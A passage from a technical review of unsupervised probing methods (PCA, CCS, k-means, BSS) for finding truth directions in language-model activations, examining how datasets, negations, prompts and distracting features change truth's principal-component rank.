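| RRC | $2v_B/(v_A + v_B)$ | 1.90 | 0.80 | 1.95 |

DRC and RRC rank truth above the rival with the large shared part, because that rival varies greatly between questions. Neither ranks truth above a rival that varies almost entirely within pairs.

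The rescaling objection also doesn't apply to RRC, because stretching a direction multiplies $v_A$ and $v_B$ by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. RRC is equivalent to whitening the individual activations and then running PCA on their differences. Whitening before the subtraction leaves the components in an order that depends on relative contrast, whereas whitening the differences themselves would destroy the order.

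Because the ratio does not depend on scale, a direction with almost no variance can have a ratio close to 2 by chance. With fewer activations than dimensions, many directions reach the maximum exactly, regardless of which property they sort the activations by. RRC therefore needs either plenty of data or a restriction to directions with appreciable variance, and that restriction makes scale relevant again.

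Schouten and Bloem tested both versions on the same Llama-2-7b activations as TPC. At the answer word, DRC's accuracy was within five points of TPC's on all nine datasets. The differences were much larger at the full stop after it, where Schouten and Bloem also scored each of the first five principal components of the difference vectors:

| Dataset | TPC | Most accurate of five components | CCS, median | DRC | RRC |
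|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 56% | Rank 4 (94%) | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | Rank 1 (99%) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Locations of cities | 51% | Rank 2 (97%) | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | Rank 2 (92%) | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Film reviews | 87% | Rank 1 (87%) | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| EntailmentBank (entailment) | 86% | Rank 1 (86%) | 93% | 89% | 90% |
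| SNLI (entailment) | 81% | Rank 1 (81%) | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 49% | Rank 5 (65%) | 47% | 48% | 47% |
| RTE (entailment) | 58% | Rank 2 (66%) | 57% | 58% | 56% |

Truth had dropped only to rank 2 on cities and Amazon reviews, and to rank 4 on number comparisons. Ordering the components by relative contrast returned it to rank 1 on all three, and the only labels needed were those that name the two sides. Schouten and Bloem suggest that TPC had found a direction with high overall variance, like the rival with the large shared part in the example.

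In COPA, the rival to truth is of the other kind. At the answer word, DRC's first direction tracked whether an answer described something good or bad, such as guests being gracious or going hungry. Its second direction predicted the right answer with 70 percent accuracy, and the second principal component did so with 71 percent accuracy, so truth ranked second by both relative contrast and variance.

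The eigenvalues can be used to detect such cases without labels. On Amazon reviews, the first DRC eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest. On COPA the first two stood out, and on SNLI the values declined gradually. CCS was less reliable on datasets whose eigenvalues were more similar in size. A single dominant eigenvalue shows that the pairs isolate one contrast, but that contrast may not be truth.

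The evidence for relative contrast conflicts with EleutherAI's results. With one wording per question, DRC's matrix is proportional to VINC's negation term, which lowered performance on the quirky models. But Schouten and Bloem tested directions on the same kind of question they had used to find them, while EleutherAI tested whether directions still worked on harder questions in contexts where the model gives false answers. Relative contrast has outperformed variance mainly at a token where TPC had failed, and there is little evidence that its directions carry over to new contexts any better.

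## How the dataset changes the rank

The choice of questions determines how much truth and competing features vary in the model's activations before normalization adjusts those activations.

### When one answer is usually right

If "yes" is the right answer to most questions, subtracting the mean of the "yes" texts removes part of the truth feature. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, tested how much this matters. They took some of the models and datasets that Burns and colleagues had used, discarded questions with one of the two right answers until the labels reached a chosen imbalance, and trained CCS on the rest. On film reviews, accuracy and AUROC both fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, the decline was milder and became considerable only at 10/90.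 These thresholds are plausible, since the truth feature keeps 64 percent of its variance at 20/80 and 36 percent at 10/90.

The measurements cover only CCS. For TPC and the other methods, Angsten and Hays argue from the extreme case in which "yes" is the right answer to every question. Subtracting the group means then leaves only random variation along the truth direction, so any method that works on these vectors should score about 50 percent.

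As in the worked example, imbalance also makes splitting at zero less accurate, even along the right direction. If the groups are normally distributed and the test set has the same imbalance, a direction that classifies 87 percent of balanced reviews correctly would classify 73 percent correctly when "positive" is right for 80 percent of the reviews, and 63 percent when it is right for 90 percent. AUROC would not change, because every review's score shifts by the same amount. The fall in AUROC therefore suggests that training on unbalanced data also produced a worse direction. Part of the decline could come from having fewer pairs, since cutting one half of the data until it makes up a tenth of the remaining questions leaves 56 percent of the original number.

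Burns and colleagues used labels to balance their datasets, so their results don't show that label-free methods work when nobody knows the balance. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic to humanity, where the right answer should almost always be "no".

Researchers can balance some questions without labels. When a question lists two options, putting them in random order makes each position right about half the time. For yes-or-no questions, adding the negation of every question would make exactly half of the right answers "yes". However, negation changes how models represent truth, so adding it may introduce another source of variance that could outrank truth.

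### Statements that differ in little except truth

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied single statements in the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Most of its main datasets each cover one topic and use one template, with statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements in these datasets separate clearly in a plot of the first two principal components.

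The design of the datasets accounts for much of this result. A fixed template removes differences in sentence structure, and a single topic removes differences in subject matter. Either kind of difference could otherwise displace truth from the leading components.

For statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", Marks and Tegmark used only numbers from 51 to 99, because features for the size of numbers dominated the top components when the range started at one. If activations moved in proportion to the number, halving the range would cut the variance due to size to about a quarter. The reduction is probably larger, because the model represents one and ten as much further apart than fifty and sixty. On a logarithmic scale, which would fit this pattern, the variance falls by a factor of more than 20. Truth can therefore rise several ranks without any change in how the model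 represents it.

The top components also depend on which token the activations come from. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop, guided by experiments in which they copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement. Copying them at the end of the statement made the model more likely to label the false statement "TRUE". When they ran PCA on activations from the last word instead, the top components sometimes captured that word. Statements ending in "China", for instance, formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

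They also tested less controlled collections: claims about companies, assorted claims written by an older language model, and CounterFact. They do not report the clear separation for these collections that they saw in the templated sets. But true and false claims in these collections did separate when they projected the activations onto the first component of the city statements. A direction that ranks first in a uniform dataset can therefore still classify statements in a varied one, where PCA might not rank it first. This is consistent with the plots by Long and colleagues, in which true and false open-domain claims overlapped on the first two components computed from those claims.

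Contrast pairs show a similar gradient. Schouten and Bloem scored each of the first five components of the difference vectors at the answer word, in layer 16 of Llama-2-7b:

| Dataset | First component | Most accurate of components 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 57% (rank 5) |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 63% (rank 2) |
| Spanish–English translations | 98% | 67% (rank 5) |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 54% (rank 5) |
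| Film reviews | 87% | 58% (rank 2) |
| EntailmentBank | 82% | 58% (rank 4) |
| SNLI | 77% | 77% (rank 3) |
| COPA | 54% | 71% (rank 2) |
| RTE | 49% | 68% (rank 2) |

Truth clearly has rank 1 on the three templated sets of facts and on the reviews. On SNLI, the first and third components are equally accurate, while the median CCS probe reaches 86 percent accuracy. The truth direction there probably lies at an angle to both components. On COPA and RTE, the second component is the most accurate of the five.

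The datasets lower in the table are more varied, but they are also harder for a model of this size, so the table doesn't show whether variety or difficulty explains the change in rank. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by choosing statements whose truth or falsehood their models were very likely to have learned.

### Mixing statements with their opposites

Mixing two kinds of statement in a dataset also complicates the result, because each kind can have a clear truth direction that differs from the other's. Marks and Tegmark ran PCA on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, both kinds separated by truth but in opposite directions, so true "larger than" statements lay on the same side as false "smaller than" ones. In the 70B model, both kinds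 separated by truth in the same direction.

In the 13B model, the axes of separation for city statements and for their negations pointed in opposite directions before layer 12, were roughly perpendicular at layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are involved. One correlates with truth in both affirmative and negated statements. The other correlates with truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones, as a feature for close association would, since "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". If only the first feature is prominent, the direction from false to true is the same for both kinds of statement. If only the second is prominent, the two directions are opposite, and if both features are prominent, the directions lie at an angle.

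The probability of the text is one candidate for the second feature. In LLaMA-2-70B, log probability correlates with truth at 0.85 for city statements but at −0.63 for their negations. To test whether probability alone could explain the results, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. On datasets where probable statements tend to be false, those probes often did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones. The model must therefore represent something relevant to truth besides probability.

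Bürger and colleagues turned the idea of two features into an explicit model. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. They approximate the activation of a statement from dataset $i$ as

$$\hat a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the dataset's mean, $t_G$ the general truth direction and $t_P$ the polarity-sensitive one. They estimate both vectors from labelled statements by least squares. Neither vector has a fixed length here, so the lengths show how strongly each feature separates the statements.

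The vector from the average false statement to the average true one is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these two vectors is

$$\frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + \lVert t_P\rVert^2}.$$

This formula reproduces all the angles that Marks and Tegmark observed, if "smaller than" plays the part of a negation:

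| Relative length | Axes of separation | Example in LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| $t_P$ much longer | Opposite | Number comparisons in 13B; cities in early layers of 13B |
| Equal | Perpendicular | Cities at layer 12 of 13B |
| $t_G$ much longer | Aligned | Number comparisons in 70B; cities in late layers of 13B |

It also predicts that the longer of the two feature vectors ranks higher. In a mixture with equal numbers of true and false statements of each kind, the general feature contributes a variance of $\lVert t_G\rVert^2$ and the polarity-sensitive feature contributes $\lVert t_P\rVert^2$. If $t_P$ ranks first, the first component will separate true from false within each kind of statement, but splitting it at zero will classify the mixture at chance. A researcher who plotted only the affirmative statements could mistake that component for a general truth direction.

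The polarity-sensitive feature doesn't apply to every opposition. In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that number comparisons separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. They conclude that the model doesn't always classify a statement as affirmative or negated. When they included statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements in German, the averaged activations still had only two significant components.

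### Subtracting a negation

The two-direction model implies that contrast pairs should remove the polarity-sensitive feature. Suppose an affirmative statement has truth value $\tau$. Its negation has truth value $-\tau$ and polarity $-1$, so the two minus signs cancel in the last term:

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat a_{\text{statement}} &= \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau\,t_P,\\
\hat a_{\text{negation}} &= \mu' - \tau\,t_G + \tau\,t_P,\\
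\hat a_{\text{statement}} - \hat a_{\text{negation}} &= (\mu - \mu') + 2\tau\,t_G.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the means of the affirmative and negated statements on the topic. The general term doubles, and the polarity-sensitive term $\tau\,t_P$ disappears because both texts share it (in the earlier notation, it belongs to $A(q)$). Subtracting the mean of each group removes $\mu - \mu'$ if all the pairs concern one topic. With several topics, this offset can differ between them, and the resulting variance can rival the variance from truth unless the researcher normalizes each topic separately.

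Doubling $t_G$ multiplies its variance by four, while the variance of noise that is independent in the two texts only doubles. Truth's variance therefore grows by at least a factor of two relative to that noise, and the main competing source of variance is also removed.

The result depends on how the pairs are constructed. If both texts are affirmative and only the country changes, the difference is $2\tau(t_G + t_P)$, and neither term cancels. If the dataset also contains pairs in which both texts are negated, their differences are $2\tau(t_G - t_P)$, and $t_P$ again competes with $t_G$ for rank. Vicidomini found this when he mixed affirmative and negated pairs. For questions answered with "Yes" or "No", $t_P$ cancels only if the model represents "No" as the same kind of negation.

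All of this follows from the model's equation. One could test it directly by taking a layer where $t_P$ outranks $t_G$ in single statements, subtracting the activation of each statement's negation from that of the statement, and checking whether the first component of the differences aligns with $t_G$. None of the studies discussed here reports such a test, but two results are relevant.

Bürger and colleagues trained CCS on statements paired with their negations, using activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. On affirmative and negated statements about unseen topics, its accuracy averaged 85 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, compared with 95 percent for a supervised classifier. A probe that followed $t_P$ would classify affirmative statements correctly and negated ones incorrectly, averaging about 50 percent. CCS must therefore have found mostly the general direction,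 as expected from the cancellation. But CCS also penalises directions that give both texts of a pair the same score, so PCA, which has no such penalty, might do worse on the same pairs.

Schouten and Bloem took four versions of each city statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and applied their relative-contrast method to all six pairings. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, which is what $\tau p$ encodes, and the third separated them by polarity. This supports the two-direction model in Llama-2-7b. It doesn't test the cancellation, because only two of the six pairings match a statement with its negation, and the polarity-sensitive feature differs within the other four.

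### Model size, layer and difficulty

Marks and Tegmark infer from their plots that small models represent surface features of a text, while larger ones represent more abstract concepts such as truth. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons support this, since they classified Spanish translations as correct or incorrect with more than 95 percent accuracy in the 13B and 70B models.

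But size alone doesn't determine the outcome. Number comparisons separate along the general direction in LLaMA3-8B but in opposite directions in the larger and older LLaMA-2-13B. The difference could also come from the layers, which differed between the two studies, or from the Llama 3 model's further training to follow instructions. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of truth directions in five other models, the largest of which was Gemma-2-27B.

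Model size may also matter less in contrast pairs. PCA on single statements grouped number comparisons by surface words in LLaMA-2-7B, but in difference vectors from a model of the same size and family, the first component classified number comparisons perfectly at the answer word. Words that appear in both texts of a pair largely cancel, so they are less likely to displace truth. The choice of token still matters, because truth ranked only fourth at the full stop, where Marks and Tegmark recorded their activations.

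The layer affects how strong the truth feature is, both on its own and relative to polarity. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements begin to separate in the early-middle layers, but statements joined by "and" begin to separate later. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, it had an AUROC near 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, it worked on both kinds. This matches the rise in the general direction's share of the variance between layers 7 and 16.

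Arithmetic truth emerges in later layers. For sums with one operation, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12. If the two groups are normally distributed, truth explains about 7 percent of the variance even along the probe's direction, so PCA has little truth-related variance to detect at that layer. A layer that works for facts about cities can therefore be too early for other questions.

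Difficulty also weakens the truth signal at the best layers. Poulis and colleagues varied the number of cities in their counting statements. The AUROC was close to 1 with two cities, which a model can check without counting. It dropped to about 0.8 with three and changed little with four or five. Length is therefore probably not the main cause of the drop, although length and difficulty increase together across their other tasks. The counting limit appeared in all four Llama and Gemma models they tested, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters, but it may not apply to larger models or to models trained to reason step by step.

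A hard dataset can therefore lower truth's rank by weakening the truth feature and by adding other variation between statements, such as which cities appear in a list. Contrast pairs would reduce the effect of this other variation, because both texts in a pair contain the same list. They would not strengthen the truth feature when the model has failed to work out whether a statement is true.

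## How the prompt changes the rank

Truth can rank first under one prompt and second under another, even if the questions stay the same. Prompt text that differs from question to question adds a property that can outrank truth. Text that is the same for every question can't add such a property directly, because subtracting the group means removes the text's average effect. But it can change how strongly the model represents truth or another property that might outrank it.

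Farquhar and colleagues tested both kinds of text on Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They compared a default prompt with a modified one on film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and topic classification. In each setting they ran PCA, CCS and k-means, which divides the difference vectors into two clusters, with 50 random seeds per method. The seed matters most for CCS because its training starts from random weights. They report all the runs, whereas Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

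### A random final word

The default film-review prompt ends in "positive" or "negative". The modified version adds a full stop after the answer, followed by "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a pair get the same word.

With Chinchilla and the default prompt, PCA, k-means and CCS all classified sentiment accurately. When the random words were inserted, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent, and PCA and k-means instead identified the inserted word with high accuracy. Many CCS runs identified the word perfectly and others did not, even though the runs differed only in their starting weights.

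The result varied with the model and the task:

| Model | Film reviews | Questions about a passage | Topic classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-70B | PCA and k-means follow the word; CCS depends on the seed | Similar, but accuracy is modest even with the default prompt | PCA and k-means follow the right answer; CCS depends on the seed |
| T5-11B | Similar to Chinchilla, with lower accuracy | Similar to Chinchilla, with lower accuracy | All three methods are near chance |
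| T5-FLAN-XXL | More resistant to the word; CCS depends on the seed | Same | Same |

In Chinchilla, the first component corresponded to the right answer to the topic questions, and the second to which word was inserted. The same two words therefore ranked above truth on one task but not on another.

Where the inserted word replaced truth as the first component, truth was still visible within the first three. In a plot of these components for Chinchilla on film reviews, the vectors form two groups according to the inserted word, and within each group they still separate by sentiment, though less clearly.

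Farquhar and colleagues also point out that a supervised probe solved the topic task in T5-11B, where the label-free methods failed. This is weaker evidence that the information was present, because they report the probe's accuracy on its own training data, and a linear classifier can fit even random labels if the activations have more coordinates than there are examples.

### Why the word does not cancel

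The subtraction cancels the inserted word's own contribution, so the word can affect the difference only by changing the effect of the answer. In an invented example with three coordinates, the first tracks the answer, the second tracks the inserted word, and the third is their product.

| Text | Answer | Word | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive", then "Banana" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "negative", then "Banana" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
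| "positive", then "Shed" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "negative", then "Shed" | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Subtracting the "negative" text from the "positive" one gives $(2, 0, 2)$ for a "Banana" review and $(2, 0, -2)$ for a "Shed" review. The second coordinate, which represents the word itself, cancels. Normalization removes the average difference, $(2, 0, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 0, -2)$. These vectors separate the reviews perfectly by inserted word, but without the third coordinate both would be zero.

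The third coordinate is the XOR of the answer and the word. Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, doubted that a language model would represent such a useless combination. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the prompt experiments, replied that models do represent it. Marks ran experiments to prove Shah wrong, but concluded in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that Shah was right. Besides the names and negations described earlier, he tested "true" or "false" in combination with "banana" or "shed". In every case he examined, a linear probe identified the XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

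Shah suggested that such combinations might be useful to a model. If $s$ is the answer and $h$ is the inserted word, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, every yes-or-no function of the two has the form

$$f(s, h) = c_0 + c_1 s + c_2 h + c_3\, sh.$$

A model that represents $s$, $h$ and $sh$ along separate directions can therefore compute any of these functions later with a weighted sum. The $sh$ direction adds little for two arbitrary words, because a weighted sum of $s$ and $h$ with a threshold already handles 14 of the 16 possible functions, all except XOR and its opposite. But Shah also argued that a model may need to combine other features with "not" to capture the effect of a negation.

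Marks objected that $N$ features have about $2^N$ such combinations, far more than a model could represent deliberately. Shah replied that combinations of three or more features are probably less useful, or less likely to arise by accident, so the number need not grow that large. Marks favors another explanation, in which many features that the model does use correlate slightly with the combination, and a probe adds up their weak signals. If so, he would expect the combination to have little variance.

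Even a feature as weak as the combination in Marks's plots could become the first component. A feature at rank 6 among single texts moves to rank 1 among difference vectors if subtraction and normalization remove everything ranked above it.

Whether an answer about a film review's sentiment is true depends on both the review and the answer, which makes a probe's success harder to interpret. Marks points out that a probe could do well by combining simple word features, such as whether the review contains "awesome" and whether the answer is "positive". High accuracy on sentiment therefore doesn't establish that the first component represents truth in general.

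### A character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a real dataset is unlikely to contain anything as drastic as the random words. In their next experiment, the prompt describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then states her opinion of the review, which is randomly positive or negative, and ends with "I think it is" and the answer.

When the prompt mentioned Alice's opinion just once, the label-free methods mostly predicted that opinion instead of the right answer, with both Chinchilla and T5-11B. On film reviews with Chinchilla, the CCS runs no longer split into two kinds. The failure occurred at every layer of Chinchilla that Farquhar and colleagues tested. In their plots, the groups follow Alice's opinion, and the right answer again appears as a weaker division within them.

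T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to Alice's view. A single mention had too little effect, so the main test on this model repeated her view in five sentences. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that training to follow instructions made the model more robust, but comparing two versions of one model can't show whether such training generally does this.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have detected only whether the answer repeats the word Alice used, rather than an opinion. This would also explain why the rival is so prominent, because repetition helps predict text, while the combination of "positive" and "Banana" does not.

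A third experiment left Alice's opinion of the final text unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options, after three worked examples. In the modified prompt, Alice is an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company and the right answer otherwise. The examples are the same in every prompt, but what they imply about Alice's answer depends on the topic of the final text. Half of the texts were about companies, so a probe that matched Alice's answers perfectly would score 0 percent on those and 100 percent on the rest, or 50 percent overall. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the texts on other topics to decide which side of the probe meant true, and reported the two scores separately.

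In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's answer on company texts. PCA and k-means usually gave the right answer, so truth stayed on the first component. The plot nevertheless shows four clusters, divided by the right answer and by whether the text is about a company. A similar second division appeared in T5-FLAN-XXL, although accuracy remained high with both prompts. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the right answer was the more prominent division partly by luck. In T5-11B, with either prompt, CCS scored only about 60 percent on topics other than companies and much better on companies. It had apparently learned to recognize companies but not to distinguish the other thirteen topics.

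### Instructions that are the same for every question

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues did not add a feature for the methods to find. They asked whether proposed answers to TruthfulQA's misconception questions were true or false. In one modified prompt, they told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. In another, they attributed the same instructions to a professor.

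With Chinchilla, both modified prompts raised accuracy above the default, especially for PCA and k-means, and true and false answers formed somewhat clearer groups in the plots. The differences were less systematic in the other two models, and T5-11B's accuracy mostly stayed near chance whatever the prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that irrelevant details of the prompt would not affect a method that detected truth. But instructions to avoid myths are arguably relevant to questions about myths, and they may change what the model computes about each answer. In that case, sensitivity to the prompt shows that truth's prominence depends on the instructions, and the first component could still track truth when truth is prominent enough. Laurito and colleagues' results on factual claims support this reading, because similar instructions raised TPC's accuracy but did not change a supervised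 probe's.

A researcher without labels still can't tell which prompt brings truth to the first component. The prompt with the best accuracy in this experiment was not the default, and Farquhar and colleagues could choose it only because they had the labels.

The misleading prefix that Burns and colleagues tested had much less effect on label-free methods. They began each prompt with questions answered incorrectly, hoping the model would continue the pattern. The prefix had little effect on most of their models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. TPC's mean accuracy over five models was 70.1 percent without the prefix and 70.0 percent with it.

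This result is consistent with the experiments on Alice's stated opinion. An opinion chosen at random for each question divides the questions into two groups, which can create a component that competes with truth. A fixed prefix doesn't divide them this way, so it would lower truth's rank only if it weakened the truth feature or strengthened some other difference between questions. The unchanged mean suggests that it usually did neither, although changes in opposite directions on individual datasets could have cancelled out.

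Ordinary differences in wording also matter. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 6.1 points for calibrated zero-shot, which uses the model's own output, between 4 and 5 for TPC, 3.2 for CCS and 2.4 for the supervised probe. TPC usually uses one component for all of a dataset's prompts, so its figure measures how consistently a single direction works across them. The first component could change more if it were computed separately for each prompt.

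Farquhar and colleagues compared a single template with several and found no major effect on accuracy. A single template was slightly better for Chinchilla on film reviews and slightly worse for both Chinchilla and T5-11B on questions about a passage. They normalized each template separately. Mixing templates hurt TPC far more in Mallen and colleagues' experiment with Mistral 7B.

### The token at which researchers read the activation

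Adding "Banana" or "Shed" also changes where the activation comes from. Farquhar and colleagues always read it at the last token, which is the answer in the default prompt and part of the inserted word in the modified one. Some of the fall in accuracy could come from reading the activation later. Schouten and Bloem found that reading at the full stop instead of the answer was enough to displace truth on Amazon reviews, even without an inserted word. But the change of token can't fully explain the random-word result, because PCA recovered the word itself. The experiment with Alice's stated opinion avoids this problem because the answer is still the last token.

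A distracting suffix after the answer has a similar effect on CCS in GPT-J. Accuracy depends heavily on the final tokens, and switching from the last layer to an earlier one improves accuracy much more with a suffix than without. A supervised probe still does well at the last layer, so that layer still contains information about the right answer. The last layer serves to predict the next token, which after a suffix may have little to do with whether the earlier answer was right. These tests used CCS, so they don't establish what happens to the first principal component.

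For single statements, by contrast, the full stop can be the better choice, since Marks and Tegmark found that the top components at the last word sometimes captured the word itself. The last word varies between statements, and centring does not remove that variation. In a contrast pair, the last word is one of two known answers, and normalization removes their average effects. The answer token is therefore less of a problem in contrast pairs, and it is the first token at which the model has processed both the question and the answer.

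### Artificial and natural rivals

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that existing label-free methods can't reliably discover what a model knows, because they find whichever feature is most prominent. They propose their modified prompts as checks for future methods. However, they inserted the distracting features themselves, and they divided the questions evenly between the two words or opinions, which maximizes the distracting feature's variance. Their results show that such a feature can displace truth, but not how often this happens in ordinary data.

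They accept the objection for "Banana" and "Shed", and expect better methods to avoid such trivial distractions. They believe the problem with opinions will persist, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent what different people and groups believe. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, since the character also accepts a statement and rejects its negation. More consistency requirements might therefore not exclude those beliefs.

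Canavan and colleagues tested naturally occurring features, using political statements from a fact-checking site with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. They wrote one prompt with the claim that the statement was left-wing and another with the claim that it was factually correct, then ended each prompt in "True" or "False" to form contrast pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, PCA and CCS followed political leaning under both prompts, so even a clear instruction to judge factual correctness didn't make correctness the first component.

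The model may not know whether many of these statements are correct, in which case the truth feature would be weak regardless of the competing feature. But components after the first still carried some information about correctness. Canavan and colleagues also combined the first 128 or 256 components into ensembles, weighting each component either by how well its predictions agreed with those of the others or by its accuracy on labelled number comparisons. On the political statements, the ensembles' predictions matched factual correctness more closely than political leaning. The ensembles did not bring a similar improvement on online comments. There, the predictions of PCA and most other methods matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even with a prompt about sexual explicitness.

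Canavan and colleagues also compared three inserted features on the same arithmetic problems. Each prompt contains a correct and an incorrect solution and claims that the first solution is more correct than the second. In one version, a professor agrees with a randomly chosen solution. In another, one solution has extra punctuation, and in the third, one solution has a different tense. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation and within 2 points with the different tense. Canavan and colleagues infer that the opinion is the most prominent of the three features. Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve PCA or CCS when the professor's opinion was present.

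A competing feature can also come from the material, without any change to the prompt. In a test of classifying sequences of computer commands as safe or malicious, accuracy was low even with balanced labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute this partly to prominent features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so length barely helped to tell them apart, but it could still vary enough between sequences to outrank the right answer.

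## What clustering and differences of class means add

In the experiments with altered prompts, k-means and PCA usually succeeded or failed together. Their agreement adds little evidence because they solve nearly the same problem. BSS depends less on variance, since it looks for tight groups at any scale. Computing the mass-mean direction requires labels, but the direction shows how much truth contributes to the variance and which components contain truth.

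### Why k-means resembles TPC

Two-group k-means divides the difference vectors into two groups to minimize the sum of squared distances from each vector to its group's mean. The usual algorithm starts from two guessed means, assigns each vector to the nearer one, recalculates the means, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Suppose the groups contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ of the $N$ vectors and have means $m_1$ and $m_2$. The total sum of squares doesn't depend on the grouping, so making the groups tighter is equivalent to moving their means apart. K-means therefore maximises

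$$B = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}\,\lVert m_1 - m_2\rVert^2 = \Big\lVert \sum_i q_i c_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $q_i = \sqrt{n_2/(N n_1)}$ for vectors in the first group and $q_i = -\sqrt{n_1/(N n_2)}$ for those in the second. The squares of these numbers sum to one.

Ding and He (2004) showed in *K-Means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* that PCA solves a relaxed version of this problem, in which $q_i$ can take any value instead of just two. The maximum of $B$ is then $N\lambda_1$, and the best $q_i$ is proportional to the projection of $c_i$ on the first component. Splitting these projections at zero gives two groups, which are TPC's classification.

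No division into two groups can therefore explain more variance than the first component does. Ding and He tested bounds of this kind on gene expression data and newsgroup texts, and found them within 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the optimal values. *Approximating K-means-type clustering via semidefinite programming* presents a PCA-based procedure that finds two clusters with at most twice the lowest possible sum of squared distances.

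These guarantees mean little when most of the variance is noise. In the worked example with $b = 4$, the total variance is 125. Grouping by the rival leaves 109 within the groups, grouping by truth leaves 116, and a random grouping leaves about 125. Even the random grouping easily meets the factor-of-two guarantee, so a nearly optimal sum doesn't imply that the groups are correct.

K-means and TPC can still give different results, because k-means is sensitive to the shape of the distribution. If the projections on a direction form two tight groups, splitting them explains almost all of the variance along it. If they form a single bell curve, splitting it in the middle explains only $2/\pi$, or 64 percent. So if the projections on the truth direction form two tight groups, k-means can split the data by truth even when a direction with a bell-shaped distribution has somewhat more variance.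 But the algorithm can also get stuck on a split along the bell-shaped direction when the split by truth is better.

### Searching for two tight groups

BSS measures how tight the groups are in relation to their separation. For a direction $\theta$, Burns and colleagues define its loss as

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\{\theta^{\top}c_i : \theta^{\top}c_i < 0\} + \operatorname{Var}\{\theta^{\top}c_i : \theta^{\top}c_i \ge 0\}}{\operatorname{Var}\{\theta^{\top}c_i\}}.$$

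The loss is a ratio of variances, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the direction. It approaches 0 for two tight groups on opposite sides of zero and is about 0.73 for a bell curve centred at zero.

The search starts from a random vector of length one. It makes 20 passes of gradient descent to reduce the loss, rescaling the vector to length one after each update. Burns and colleagues repeat this from 20 random starting points and keep the direction with the lowest loss. When they use several datasets, they average the loss over them. BSS resembles linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating labelled groups, but uses the sign of the projection in place of labels.

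The table compares the truth direction from the worked example with four others that a method could choose instead. TPC chooses the direction with the highest variance, k-means chooses the one whose split explains the most variance, and BSS chooses the one with the lowest loss.

| Direction | Variance | Variance explained by the split | BSS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: groups at ±3, noise variance 0.1 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 0.02 |
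| Rival: groups at ±4, noise variance 0.1 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 0.01 |
| Rival: groups at ±4, noise variance 1 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 0.12 |
| Rival: bell curve | 12.0 | 7.6 | 0.73 |
| Rival: wider bell curve | 16.0 | 10.2 | 0.73 |

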